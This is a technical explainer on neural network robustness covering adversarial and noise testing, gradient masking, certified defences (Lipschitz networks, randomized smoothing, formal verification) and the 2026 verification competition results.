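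Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel found that 98 robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 87.49% on such pictures, while the best ordinary model reached 99.50%. Part of that gap comes from the robust models' older designs. When they were compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.59 percentage points, though more than half of these comparisons used a design that was only similar. The leaderboard is a poor guide to which training method is best because, as *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out, its entries differ in architecture, training budget and use of synthetic pictures.

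### Random noise and common corruptions

The simplest average-case measure is the flip rate, the share of input pairs in which the two inputs get different decisions. A tester might add noise to 1,000 pictures and count how many decisions change, without needing any labels. The same count works for a language model if each pair consists of two wordings of the same question.

The flip rate can be much higher than the loss of accuracy. Suppose that, out of 1,000 answers, noise changes 40 from correct to wrong, 30 from wrong to correct, and 10 from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, but the flip rate is 8%.

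Corruption tests simulate conditions that arise by accident, such as fog, blur and poor light. CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test pictures with each type of corruption applied at five levels of severity. In the table kept by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network averages 73.46% accuracy on these pictures, and the best model averages 92.78%.

Networks that resist attacks do not reliably resist corruptions. On 1,000 pictures with the heaviest fog, the ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Croce and colleagues add that adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10-C when results are averaged over all corruption types. On the ImageNet equivalent, however, the one adversarially trained model in their table scores 36.09%, below the 39.48% of a smaller ordinary network.

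In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) measure how a network's error grows with input noise. At noise level σ, they add normally distributed noise to each numerical input, with a standard deviation σ times that of the input. They repeat the draw many times and find θ, the 95th percentile of the error. Their robustness curve plots θ, divided by the error without noise, against σ.

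When Levene and Harris added noise to every pixel, the error of an MNIST network doubled at a σ of about 0.15. When each pixel had only a one-in-four chance of receiving noise, the error doubled at about 0.46. The error of a network that predicts heart disease had not doubled even at σ = 1, but they left its categorical inputs, such as diagnostic codes, unaltered.

For classifiers, the error is based on the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, so it can double without any decision flipping. In a two-class problem, this happens when the probability of the correct class falls from 0.90 to about 0.86. Someone who cares about decisions would also need to plot the flip rate.

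Levene and Harris also use their curves to rank five datasets by robustness, but they first rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1, which discards how large the error became. A network predicting cancer death rates from the calendar year ranks first, although its fitted curve implies an error about 94 times the original at σ = 1. The heart-disease network, whose error did not double, ranks fourth. The unscaled curves are therefore a better guide than the ranking.

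### Passing 10,000 random trials

A model can do extremely well on random noise and still fail a worst-case test. Take a linear classifier for 784-pixel pictures and an input on which the correct answer leads by 2. Suppose that changing any one pixel by 0.01 changes the lead by 0.01, and that brightening a pixel raises the lead for half the pixels and lowers it for the other half.

In a random trial, each pixel independently goes up or down by 0.01 with equal probability. Most of the effects cancel out, so the change in the lead has a standard deviation of only 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. The decision flips only if the lead falls by 2, which is more than seven standard deviations. The chance of seeing even one flip is below one in ten million for 10,000 trials and below one in 100,000 for a million trials.

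An attacker who knows the weights moves every pixel in the direction that lowers the lead. At 0.01 per pixel, the lead falls by 784 × 0.01 = 7.84, almost four times the drop needed to flip the decision. A change of 0.0026 per pixel would be enough.

The 10,000 successes do support a narrower claim. If a test produces no flips in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that the flip probability is below about 3/*n*, or 0.03% here. That may be enough for an engineer whose camera has noise similar to the test's, but it doesn't rule out a flip caused by a deliberately chosen perturbation.

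### Defences that only looked strong

Worst-case tests can also mislead, because a gradient attack fails when the gradient is uninformative. Suppose the toy classifier first rounds both brightnesses to two decimal places. A tiny change in brightness then affects neither score, so the gradient is zero, and FGSM and PGD both return the input unchanged. A tester relying on them would report perfect robustness, even though lowering red by 0.01 and raising green by 0.01 still flips the decision.

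In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine had argued that their defences withstood attackers with full access to the network. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, wrong, random or numerically unusable, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the other partially.

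One of the six, by Guo and colleagues, transformed each photograph before classification to remove any adversarial perturbation. The usual attacks could not compute a useful gradient through this step. Because the transformed photograph was still nearly the same as the original, Athalye and colleagues applied the transformation when computing the network's answer but treated it as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but good enough for the attack to succeed over many steps. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a typical change of 0.005 per pixel, the defence's accuracy fell to 0%.

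Athalye and colleagues list several signs that gradients are misleading an attack:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the network's internals succeed more often than attacks with it.
- Random sampling finds harmful changes where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising ε does not raise the success rate, or an attack with no limit at all still fails on some inputs.

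They warn that these signs may not catch every case. Adversarial training showed none of them. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 47% accuracy with perturbations limited to 0.031, in line with its developers' claims.

RobustBench now tries to exclude such defences by generally accepting only models that have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop when classifying. *Auto-ART* screens models before the main test, and one of its checks compares the results of attacks with and without access to the network's internals.

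### The CLEVER score

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted a measure that did not depend on the choice of attack. They started from a lower bound on the smallest harmful change. If *f*_c is the score of the current decision and *f*_j the score of another answer, no perturbation smaller than

min over *j* of (*f*_c(*x*) − *f*_j(*x*)) / *L*_j

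can flip the decision. Here *L*_j is the Lipschitz constant of the gap between the two scores in the region around *x*. For the toy classifier at 0.50 and 0.49, this gives the exact distance to the boundary, 0.0057.

The steepest slope anywhere in the region, *L*_j, is hard to compute for a deep network. CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates it by measuring the gradient at many random points and applying extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The method works on large ImageNet networks, and Weng and colleagues report that its scores agree with the sizes of perturbations found by strong attacks.

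If the sample misses the steepest places, though, the estimate of *L*_j is too low and the score overstates the safe distance. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) constructs a case in which this is almost certain to happen. Rounding every pixel to one of 255 levels barely changes a picture, and a vulnerable network remains so. But with the rounding included, the network's gradient is zero at almost every point, so CLEVER treats the network as constant and rates it highly robust.

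CLEVER can fail even on Lipschitz functions, the only kind it is meant for. Rounding is not Lipschitz, but Goodfellow makes it so by replacing each jump with a very steep, narrow ramp. A random sample will almost never land on a ramp, and CLEVER's output doesn't show when the sample has missed them. As Goodfellow notes, CLEVER only estimates a bound, so its result can't be treated as one.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), the CLEVER group's reply, says that the method avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients by using the network's scores before they are converted to probabilities. It adds that when many points are sampled, some are likely to lie outside a region of masked gradients, but it acknowledges that layers such as rounding need separate treatment. Sampling more points helps little against Goodfellow's ramps, because the flat parts cover nearly the whole region. CLEVER can still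 be useful for comparing ordinary networks, but its score is not a certificate.

### What to report

ISO/IEC technical report 24029-1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), describes methods but sets no pass mark. The tester first states the robustness goal and the metrics, then plans and runs the tests, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system has met the goal. A written protocol records the tests' rationale, objectives, design, planned analysis and conduct. For statistical tests, the tester must also choose suitable data, the model's settings (such as numerical precision), the metrics and a method for reaching the decision.

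The goal has to be specific enough to test. ISO/IEC rejects "robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained" as too vague, because the same network could meet it fully or not at all depending on the input. A testable goal for the traffic-light classifier would be "a flip rate below 1% when each brightness changes by up to 0.01 at random."

*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (*ACM Computing Surveys*, June 2026) treats robustness to attacks and robustness to accidental corruption as separate properties. For attacks, it pairs upper bounds from testing with lower bounds from formal verification. For corruption, it favours widely recognised benchmarks. It calls for standard certification procedures or benchmarks so that models can be compared fairly.

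By these standards, "73.71% robust" is incomplete without the dataset, the distance measure and ε, the attacks used and the accuracy on unaltered inputs. Results for random noise and corruptions belong on separate lines. Even when all of this is reported, ISO/IEC cautions that test inputs are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee how a system will perform.

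## Proving that a decision cannot change

A certificate is a radius around an input, computed from the network, within which the decision provably cannot change. A failed attack does not prove this. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certificate is at least as large as a stated radius. Robust accuracy at that radius is at least this share and at most the accuracy left after an attack.

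To prove that a decision cannot change, a designer can build a network whose scores provably change slowly as the input changes, average a network's decisions over random noise, or run a separate program that accounts for every input in a region. These methods cover only the network's own decision, so a system that also applies rules needs a further proof.

### From the margin to a radius

Suppose a network's scores have a known Lipschitz constant *L*, with ℓ2 distance used for both inputs and scores. Let *m* be the margin and δ the perturbation.

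1. Because the scores are Lipschitz, the list of scores moves by at most *L* · ‖δ‖₂.
2. A flip requires some rival score to catch the winning one. The shortest movement that achieves this lowers the winner by *m*/2, raises the rival by *m*/2 and leaves every other score alone.
3. The length of that movement is √((*m*/2)² + (*m*/2)²) = *m*/√2.
4. The decision therefore cannot flip while *L* · ‖δ‖₂ is less than *m*/√2, which gives the certificate

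*m* / (√2 · *L*)

If the two highest scores are 3.0 and 1.6, the margin is 1.4. The scores would meet at 2.3 if each moved by 0.7, so with *L* = 1 the certificate is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. With *L* = 100, it would be about 0.0099.

The certificate is usually smaller than the real distance to the boundary. For the toy traffic-light classifier at brightnesses of 0.50 and 0.49, the margin is 0.04 and *L* is 4, so the certificate is 0.0071, while the actual ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 0.008. The certificate is smaller because the formula allows both scores to change at a rate of 4, but the red score changes at a rate of only 3.

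Brau and colleagues point out that this takes little computation. The scores come from a single pass through the network, and the rest is one subtraction and one division. The difficulty is finding a value of *L* that is both valid and small.

### Layers that cannot stretch distances

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a valid constant for the whole network. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, has a constant of 1.

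The product is usually far too large, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer turns (*a*, *b*) into (2*a*, 0.5*b*), and the next halves the first number and doubles the second. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together leave (*a*, *b*) unchanged, so their actual constant is 1. After ten such pairs, the product is 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the certificate shrinks from 0.99 to less than a millionth.

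A better estimate of *L* would not be enough, since ordinary training does nothing to keep the decision boundary away from the inputs. Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 picture, but moving the picture an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07 reduced the margin to zero, so no valid certificate could have exceeded that distance. On the same picture, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certificate of about 0.24.

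Such networks consist entirely of 1-Lipschitz layers, meaning layers with a constant of at most 1, so the product of the constants is at most 1 however deep the network is. The best matrices for these layers are orthogonal, which means they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A matrix that shrank some directions would also be 1-Lipschitz, but the shrinkage would accumulate over many layers and leave very small margins.

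There are several ways to keep the weights orthogonal during training. One is to add a penalty, but this makes them only approximately orthogonal, so the Lipschitz constant is no longer exactly 1. Another is to compute the weights from an unconstrained matrix, using a formula whose result is always orthogonal. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ. A third is to restrict the training updates so that the weights stay orthogonal after each one.

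A 1-Lipschitz network can still have tiny margins, so training must also enlarge them. Training with the extra answer ⊥, which is for inputs too close to a boundary, can do this. The score of ⊥ is the runner-up's score plus √2 · *L* · ε, so ⊥ has the highest score whenever the certified radius is smaller than ε. Ordinary training treats ⊥ as a wrong answer and so pushes the correct answer's score above it.

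### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach to two billion parameters. Earlier networks of the kind mostly had no more than 32 million, and larger ones gained little. In LipNeXt, each position in the picture carries a list of features, and each block of the network processes them as follows:

1. It adds a learned number that marks the position.
2. It multiplies the features by an orthogonal matrix.
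3. It moves a quarter of the features by one position, a sixteenth in each of the four directions, wrapping around at the edges.
4. It reverses the earlier multiplication and applies another orthogonal matrix.
5. It replaces three-quarters of the features with their absolute values.

None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. The shifts replace convolutions, the weighted sums over neighbouring pixels that most image networks use. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign, so that exactly one of its weights is non-zero and that weight is 1 or −1. Removing the shifts lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 85.0% to 62.2%.

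The main results, with all radii in ℓ2, are:

| Data and model | Unaltered pictures | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 512 million, extra generated pictures | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100, 512 million, extra generated pictures | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% | – |
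| ImageNet, 2 billion, trained for the small radius | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, 2 billion, trained for the large radius | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and a perturbation of ℓ2 length 36/255 changes each by about two-thirds of one brightness level if it is spread evenly, or changes a single value by 36 levels if it is concentrated there.

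LipNeXt's 22.4% at radius 1 on ImageNet is a large gain over the 14.2% certified by the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison. Only 1.3 points of that gain came from doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters, so increasing size alone is an inefficient way to make further progress. On CIFAR-10, however, an older design called AOL does better among networks trained without generated pictures, certifying 49.0% at radius 108/255 against 45.9% for the better of the two LipNeXt models. AOL gives up accuracy on unaltered pictures to achieve this, reaching only 71.6%.

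### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, without constraining its layers. It makes many copies of an input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and runs the original classifier on all of them. The smoothed classifier's decision is the most common answer. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the proportion of copies that receive each answer cannot change abruptly, even if the original classifier is erratic.

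Converting this into a radius uses Φ(*z*), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹. In the simplest case, the classifier has one flat boundary and outputs A on the near side and B on the far side.

1. If the input lies a distance *t* inside region A, a noisy copy stays there with probability *p*_A = Φ(*t*/σ). Hence Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) = *t*/σ.
2. Moving the input a distance *r* towards the boundary reduces *t* by *r*, so Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) falls by *r*/σ.
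3. A flat boundary is the worst case. Brau and colleagues cite a lemma by Salman and colleagues according to which Φ⁻¹ of an answer's probability never changes by more than *r*/σ, whatever the original classifier.
4. A perturbation of length *r* can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) by at most *r*/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(*p*_B), for the runner-up B, by at most *r*/σ. The two can't meet until 2*r*/σ equals the gap between them.

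Solving for *r* gives the certified ℓ2 radius:

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. More noise does not always increase the radius. If doubling σ to 1.0 lowered *p*_A to 0.7 and raised *p*_B to 0.3, the radius would shrink to 0.52. A network that was not trained on noisy pictures tends to misclassify them, so useful certificates usually require training with noise, which can reduce accuracy on clean pictures.

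No formula gives the two probabilities for a deep network, so a program must estimate them by sampling and use a cautious lower limit for *p*_A. If 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies receive answer A, then *p*_A is at least about 0.890 at 99.9% confidence. Taking *p*_B to be at most the remaining 0.110 gives a radius of 0.61 instead of 0.64. Even if all 10,000 copies received answer A, the limit would be 0.9993 and the radius 1.60. With 100,000 copies, the radius would be 1.91, so using ten times as many copies extends the largest possible radius by about a fifth.

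In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) put the usual requirement at 10,000 to 100,000 passes per input. The guarantee is also probabilistic. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong because the sample happened to be favourable. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable where security is critical. A user who wants more confidence needs more samples to keep the same radius.

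Lin and colleagues replace most of the passes through the network with a calculation. Their method runs the network once, approximates its response to noise with a linear formula, and uses that formula to derive an approximate probability distribution for the answers. It then samples from this distribution, which takes much less computation than running the network again. They report nearly ten times less computation per input on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4. They also offer a theoretical argument that the certificates remain valid. However, the confidence limit accounts only for random error in sampling from the approximate distribution. If the linear formula is inaccurate, the radius may be too large, and taking more samples will not correct it.

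### Tracking every input in a region

Verification leaves the network as it is and asks whether any input in a given region changes the decision. Interval bound propagation is the simplest method. It replaces each number in the network with a range and calculates the next layer's ranges from the previous ones. Take a network with two inputs:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₁ − 0.5 · *h*₂

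At the input (1, 0), *y* is 0.5. If each input can vary by up to 0.1, *x*₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and *x*₂ in [−0.1, 0.1]. Both *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ then lie in [0.8, 1.2], and ReLU changes nothing because neither can be negative. The method's lower bound on *y* combines the smallest *h*₁ with the largest *h*₂, which gives 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The upper bound is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, so the method gives the range [0.2, 0.8].

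The true range of *y* is [0.3, 0.7]. To make *h*₁ as small as 0.8, *x*₁ must be 0.9 and *x*₂ must be 0.1, but then *h*₂ is 1.0 and cannot be 1.2. Intervals ignore that *h*₁ and *h*₂ depend on the same inputs. If the decision flips when *y* drops below 0.25, the decision is robust here, but intervals can't prove it. This imprecision builds up from layer to layer.

Linear bounds preserve the connection between values by expressing each one in terms of the inputs. In this region, *h*₁ is exactly *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *h*₂ is *x*₁ + *x*₂, so *y* = 0.5*x*₁ − 1.5*x*₂. This gives *y* a range of 0.5 ± (0.05 + 0.15), or [0.3, 0.7], which is its true range.

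The answer is no longer exact when the input to a ReLU can be either negative or positive. Let each network input vary by 0.6, so that both sums lie in [−0.2, 2.2]. A straight line can't follow the bend at zero, so the method encloses ReLU between two lines. If *z* stands for the input to the ReLU, the upper line runs from 0 at *z* = −0.2 to 2.2 at *z* = 2.2. The lower line is *az*, where *a* can be any number from 0 to 1. To bound *y* from below, we need the lower line for *h*₁ and the upper line for *h*₂. The best choice is *a* = 0.458, for which the *x*₁ terms cancel:

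*y* ≥ −0.917*x*₂ − 0.092 ≥ −0.642

The true minimum is −0.6, and intervals give −1.1. Verification programs search for good values of *a* automatically.

If the decision flips when *y* drops below −0.62, the linear bound of −0.642 just fails to prove it robust. Branch and bound then divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Here it can split on the sign of *x*₁ + *x*₂:

- If the sum is negative, *h*₂ is 0 and *y* equals *h*₁, which is at least 0.
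- If the sum is zero or positive, *h*₂ is exactly *x*₁ + *x*₂. With *a* = 0.5, *y* is at least −*x*₂, which is at least −0.6.

No case goes below −0.6, so the decision can't flip. If a bound is still too loose to prove this, the program splits again, and meanwhile it can search each case for a real counterexample. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A verifier that uses bounds without splitting is incomplete and sometimes returns "unknown".

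### Why exact verification can take so long

With *k* ReLUs whose inputs can be positive or negative, there can be 2ᵏ cases, which is more than a quadrillion when *k* is 50. Good bounds eliminate most cases early, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. As Brau and colleagues recount, Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it, but an efficient method for deciding whether one exists would also solve thousands of other problems for which no efficient method is known.

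One of these problems, 3-SAT, shows why verification is hard. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause might be "*a* or not *b* or *c*". If true is 1 and false is 0, a single ReLU can check this clause, because ReLU(*b* − *a* − *c*) is 1 when the clause fails and 0 otherwise. A network can add up the failures over all clauses, and other ReLUs can detect any input strictly between 0 and 1. Finding an input with no failures and no in-between values means solving the 3-SAT problem, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve 3-SAT fast.

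Verification is hard in the worst case, but not every problem is hard. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems of this sort, with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them.

### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run each team's tool on comparable rented hardware, with a time limit for every problem. A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none if it gives no answer, and loses 150 for an incorrect answer. The 2025 contest ranked seven tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 contest had thirteen, with 3,373 problems in the main track and 245 in a second track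 for benchmarks that fewer teams had voted for.

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won both tracks and had also won in 2025. It scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 2,279. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months, largely by directing Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, was third with 1,814.

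The benchmarks covered aircraft collision avoidance, image and malware classification, object detection, database software, power grids and the control of drones, along with artificial problems that test the verifiers themselves. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on some of the benchmarks were:

| Task | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Not solved |
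|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Malware classification | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Power grids | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers trained to be provable | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The last column combines timeouts, errors and answers of "unknown". The overall figure of 94% is somewhat inflated, because almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with only 128 hidden units. Without them, it is 91%. Most of the unsolved problems involve images. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude problems that simple linear bounds could already prove, so those rows are a poor guide to how often verification fails on typical pictures.

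SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much splitting a problem into cases adds. It runs a PGD attack and then tries linear bounds without any splitting. It solved 1,551 problems, just under half. On the malware classifiers, it was only one proof behind the winner. On the image classifiers trained to be provable, it found all 11 known counterexamples but completed no proofs.

Verifiers may contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. The organisers could penalise a false proof only if someone produced a counterexample, and the proposers had left out nearly all the transformer problems that have one. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so its transformer results need independent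 confirmation.

The clearest evidence on timeouts comes from the six networks behind the last row of the table. Their training had aimed at making proofs easy. Before the contest, a member of the organising team ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each network, allowing 1,000 seconds per picture. These are the results for changes of up to ε in every colour value:

| Data and ε (ℓ∞) | Network | Unaltered pictures | Certified | Timed out |
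|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In the first two rows, the wide network appears less robust than the standard one, but the timeouts make this uncertain. The wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, and the standard network's anywhere from 66.04% to 72.62%. Making a network larger can therefore lower its certified accuracy just by making it harder to verify.

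### When rounding decides the answer

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A system that brakes whenever the total exceeds 0.6 would brake with the first order but not the second. Two programs that run the same network can therefore produce different decisions for an input that lies almost exactly on the decision boundary.

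Earlier editions of VNN-COMP dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. But relaxing the limits changes the problem. One tool could correctly prove that no counterexample existed within the original limits, while another found one just outside them, and the judges might have had to accept both answers.

The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers run each submitted input through a fixed version of the network software and check the resulting scores:

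- If the scores violate the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and it refutes any tool that reported a proof.
- If they violate it only when allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool receives full points, but its counterexample cannot count against another tool's proof.

For instance, if a rival answer needs a score of 2 to win and the reference run gives it 1.99995, the input falls under the second rule. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The fixed software makes the verdicts repeatable, but it also rounds, so another computer might still classify the closest cases differently.

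Rounding and computational shortcuts can make Lipschitz certificates wrong too. A common way to calculate how far a layer can stretch its input approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes *L* too small and the certified radius too large. If the true constant is 1.05 and the program uses 1.00, it reports the radius of 0.94 in the first example as 0.99. Calculating *L* from above avoids this error. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the software that Leino's group published for its globally robust networks. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, although an even larger share had adversarial examples within that distance. LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic, and its weights are orthogonal only up to small errors. Its certificates are valid only if those errors do not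 push the constant above 1.

### Choosing between the methods

| | Guarantee | Work per input | Largest systems shown | Usual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz networks | certain, if the constant is valid | one pass | ImageNet, 2 billion parameters | ℓ2 |
| Randomized smoothing | holds with a chosen confidence, often 99.9% | 10,000 to 100,000 passes | ImageNet, with any classifier | ℓ2 |
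| Complete verification | proof or counterexample, if the tool is correct and finishes | under a second to more than 1,000 seconds | 138 million parameters in a few cases, otherwise mostly far smaller | ℓ∞ |

A Lipschitz network suits a system that must issue a certificate with every decision, but the designer must choose it before training. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer, the design behind most language models, has certificates comparable in size to those of convolutional networks. Designers can add smoothing to an existing classifier if it tolerates noise. Verification handles the widest range of questions, including whether an output stays within limits or rises whenever an input does. It fits small controllers that engineers can check once before deployment.

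Certified accuracies for different distances are hard to compare, but the distances can be roughly converted. If no colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture changes by more than ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is at most √3072 · ε, or about 55ε. An ℓ2 certificate of 108/255 therefore covers every change of up to 1.9/255 per value. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of test pictures at that ℓ2 radius, while the standard-width network in the contest reached 66.04% at 2/255 per value. This comparison puts LipNeXt at a disadvantage, since its certificates also cover much larger changes to a few values.

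At a perturbation limit of 8/255, certified accuracy is far below accuracy under attack. The best CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack, while the best certified accuracy in the contest's set is 35.49%. Slow verification explains very little of this gap. Only 1.34% of the certified network's pictures timed out, so its true robust accuracy can't exceed 36.83%. Most of the gap comes from the network itself, which classifies only 57.19% of unaltered pictures correctly, far fewer than the leaderboard model. Training a network so that a program can prove its decisions stable currently lowers its accuracy substantially.

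## Why small changes cause large swings

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network loses all its accuracy when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* found that even the two closest training pictures with different labels differ by 0.212 in at least one colour value, almost seven times as much. A decision boundary could therefore lie much further from the training pictures, and researchers disagree about why training does not produce one that does.

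### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives the simplest explanation. Take a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, each weighted 0.02 or −0.02, whose decision depends on whether the weighted sum is positive. A perturbation moves every input up or down by 0.01.

- If each change has the same sign as its weight, every input adds 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, and the score rises by 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.0.
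- If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02.

With 10,000 inputs, the aligned change is 100 times as effective. This factor is the square root of the number of inputs, so with a million inputs it would be 1,000. The perturbation's effect on the score grows with the number of inputs, while its ℓ∞ size stays at 0.01. This explanation requires only a weighted sum, whereas earlier ones relied on the highly non-linear behaviour of neural networks.

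Whether a movement of 2.0 flips the decision depends on the starting score, which is also a sum over 10,000 inputs. Suppose each input is 0.5 or −0.5. If the input signs are unrelated to the weight signs, the score is typically about 1, and an aligned change of just over 0.005 per input flips the decision. If every input has the same sign as its weight, the score is 100, and the attacker needs 0.5 per input. A classifier with many inputs is therefore fragile only if its weights also match the inputs poorly.

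The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that small perturbations can flip the decision of any linear classifier when the score is much smaller than the length of the weight vector. It also shows that if the learned weights point in a very different direction from the true ones, adversarial examples exist even where the classifier's margin is larger than the true margin. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) offers a rival explanation based on this kind of misalignment, in which the learned boundary tilts so that it passes close to the data.

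*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested how far deep networks depart from linearity. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and the paper's method computes exactly where a straight path between two inputs crosses from one piece to the next. A picture and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, which would not happen if the network were linear around the picture. Paths in the FGSM direction also crossed significantly more pieces than paths in random directions. These results rule out the strict form of the linear explanation, but many small contributions can still add up even when the network's slope keeps changing along the path.

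### Amplification through layers

In a deep network, each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, so small input changes can add up. The next layer then sums the changed outputs. If each of ten layers enlarged a change by a factor of 1.5, the change would end up about 58 times as large. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, which limit how much each layer can enlarge any change, usually overstates this growth.

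*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* estimated how much networks actually amplify small changes. Around each test picture, it searched for the change that maximised the total movement of all the output scores divided by the largest change in any colour value. On CIFAR-10, this ratio averaged 426 for an ordinary network, 26 for an adversarially trained one, and 13 for one trained with TRADES, a related method that penalises differences between the outputs for a picture and its altered version. Their accuracies under a ten-step PGD attack were 0%, 43.5% and 48.6%, respectively.

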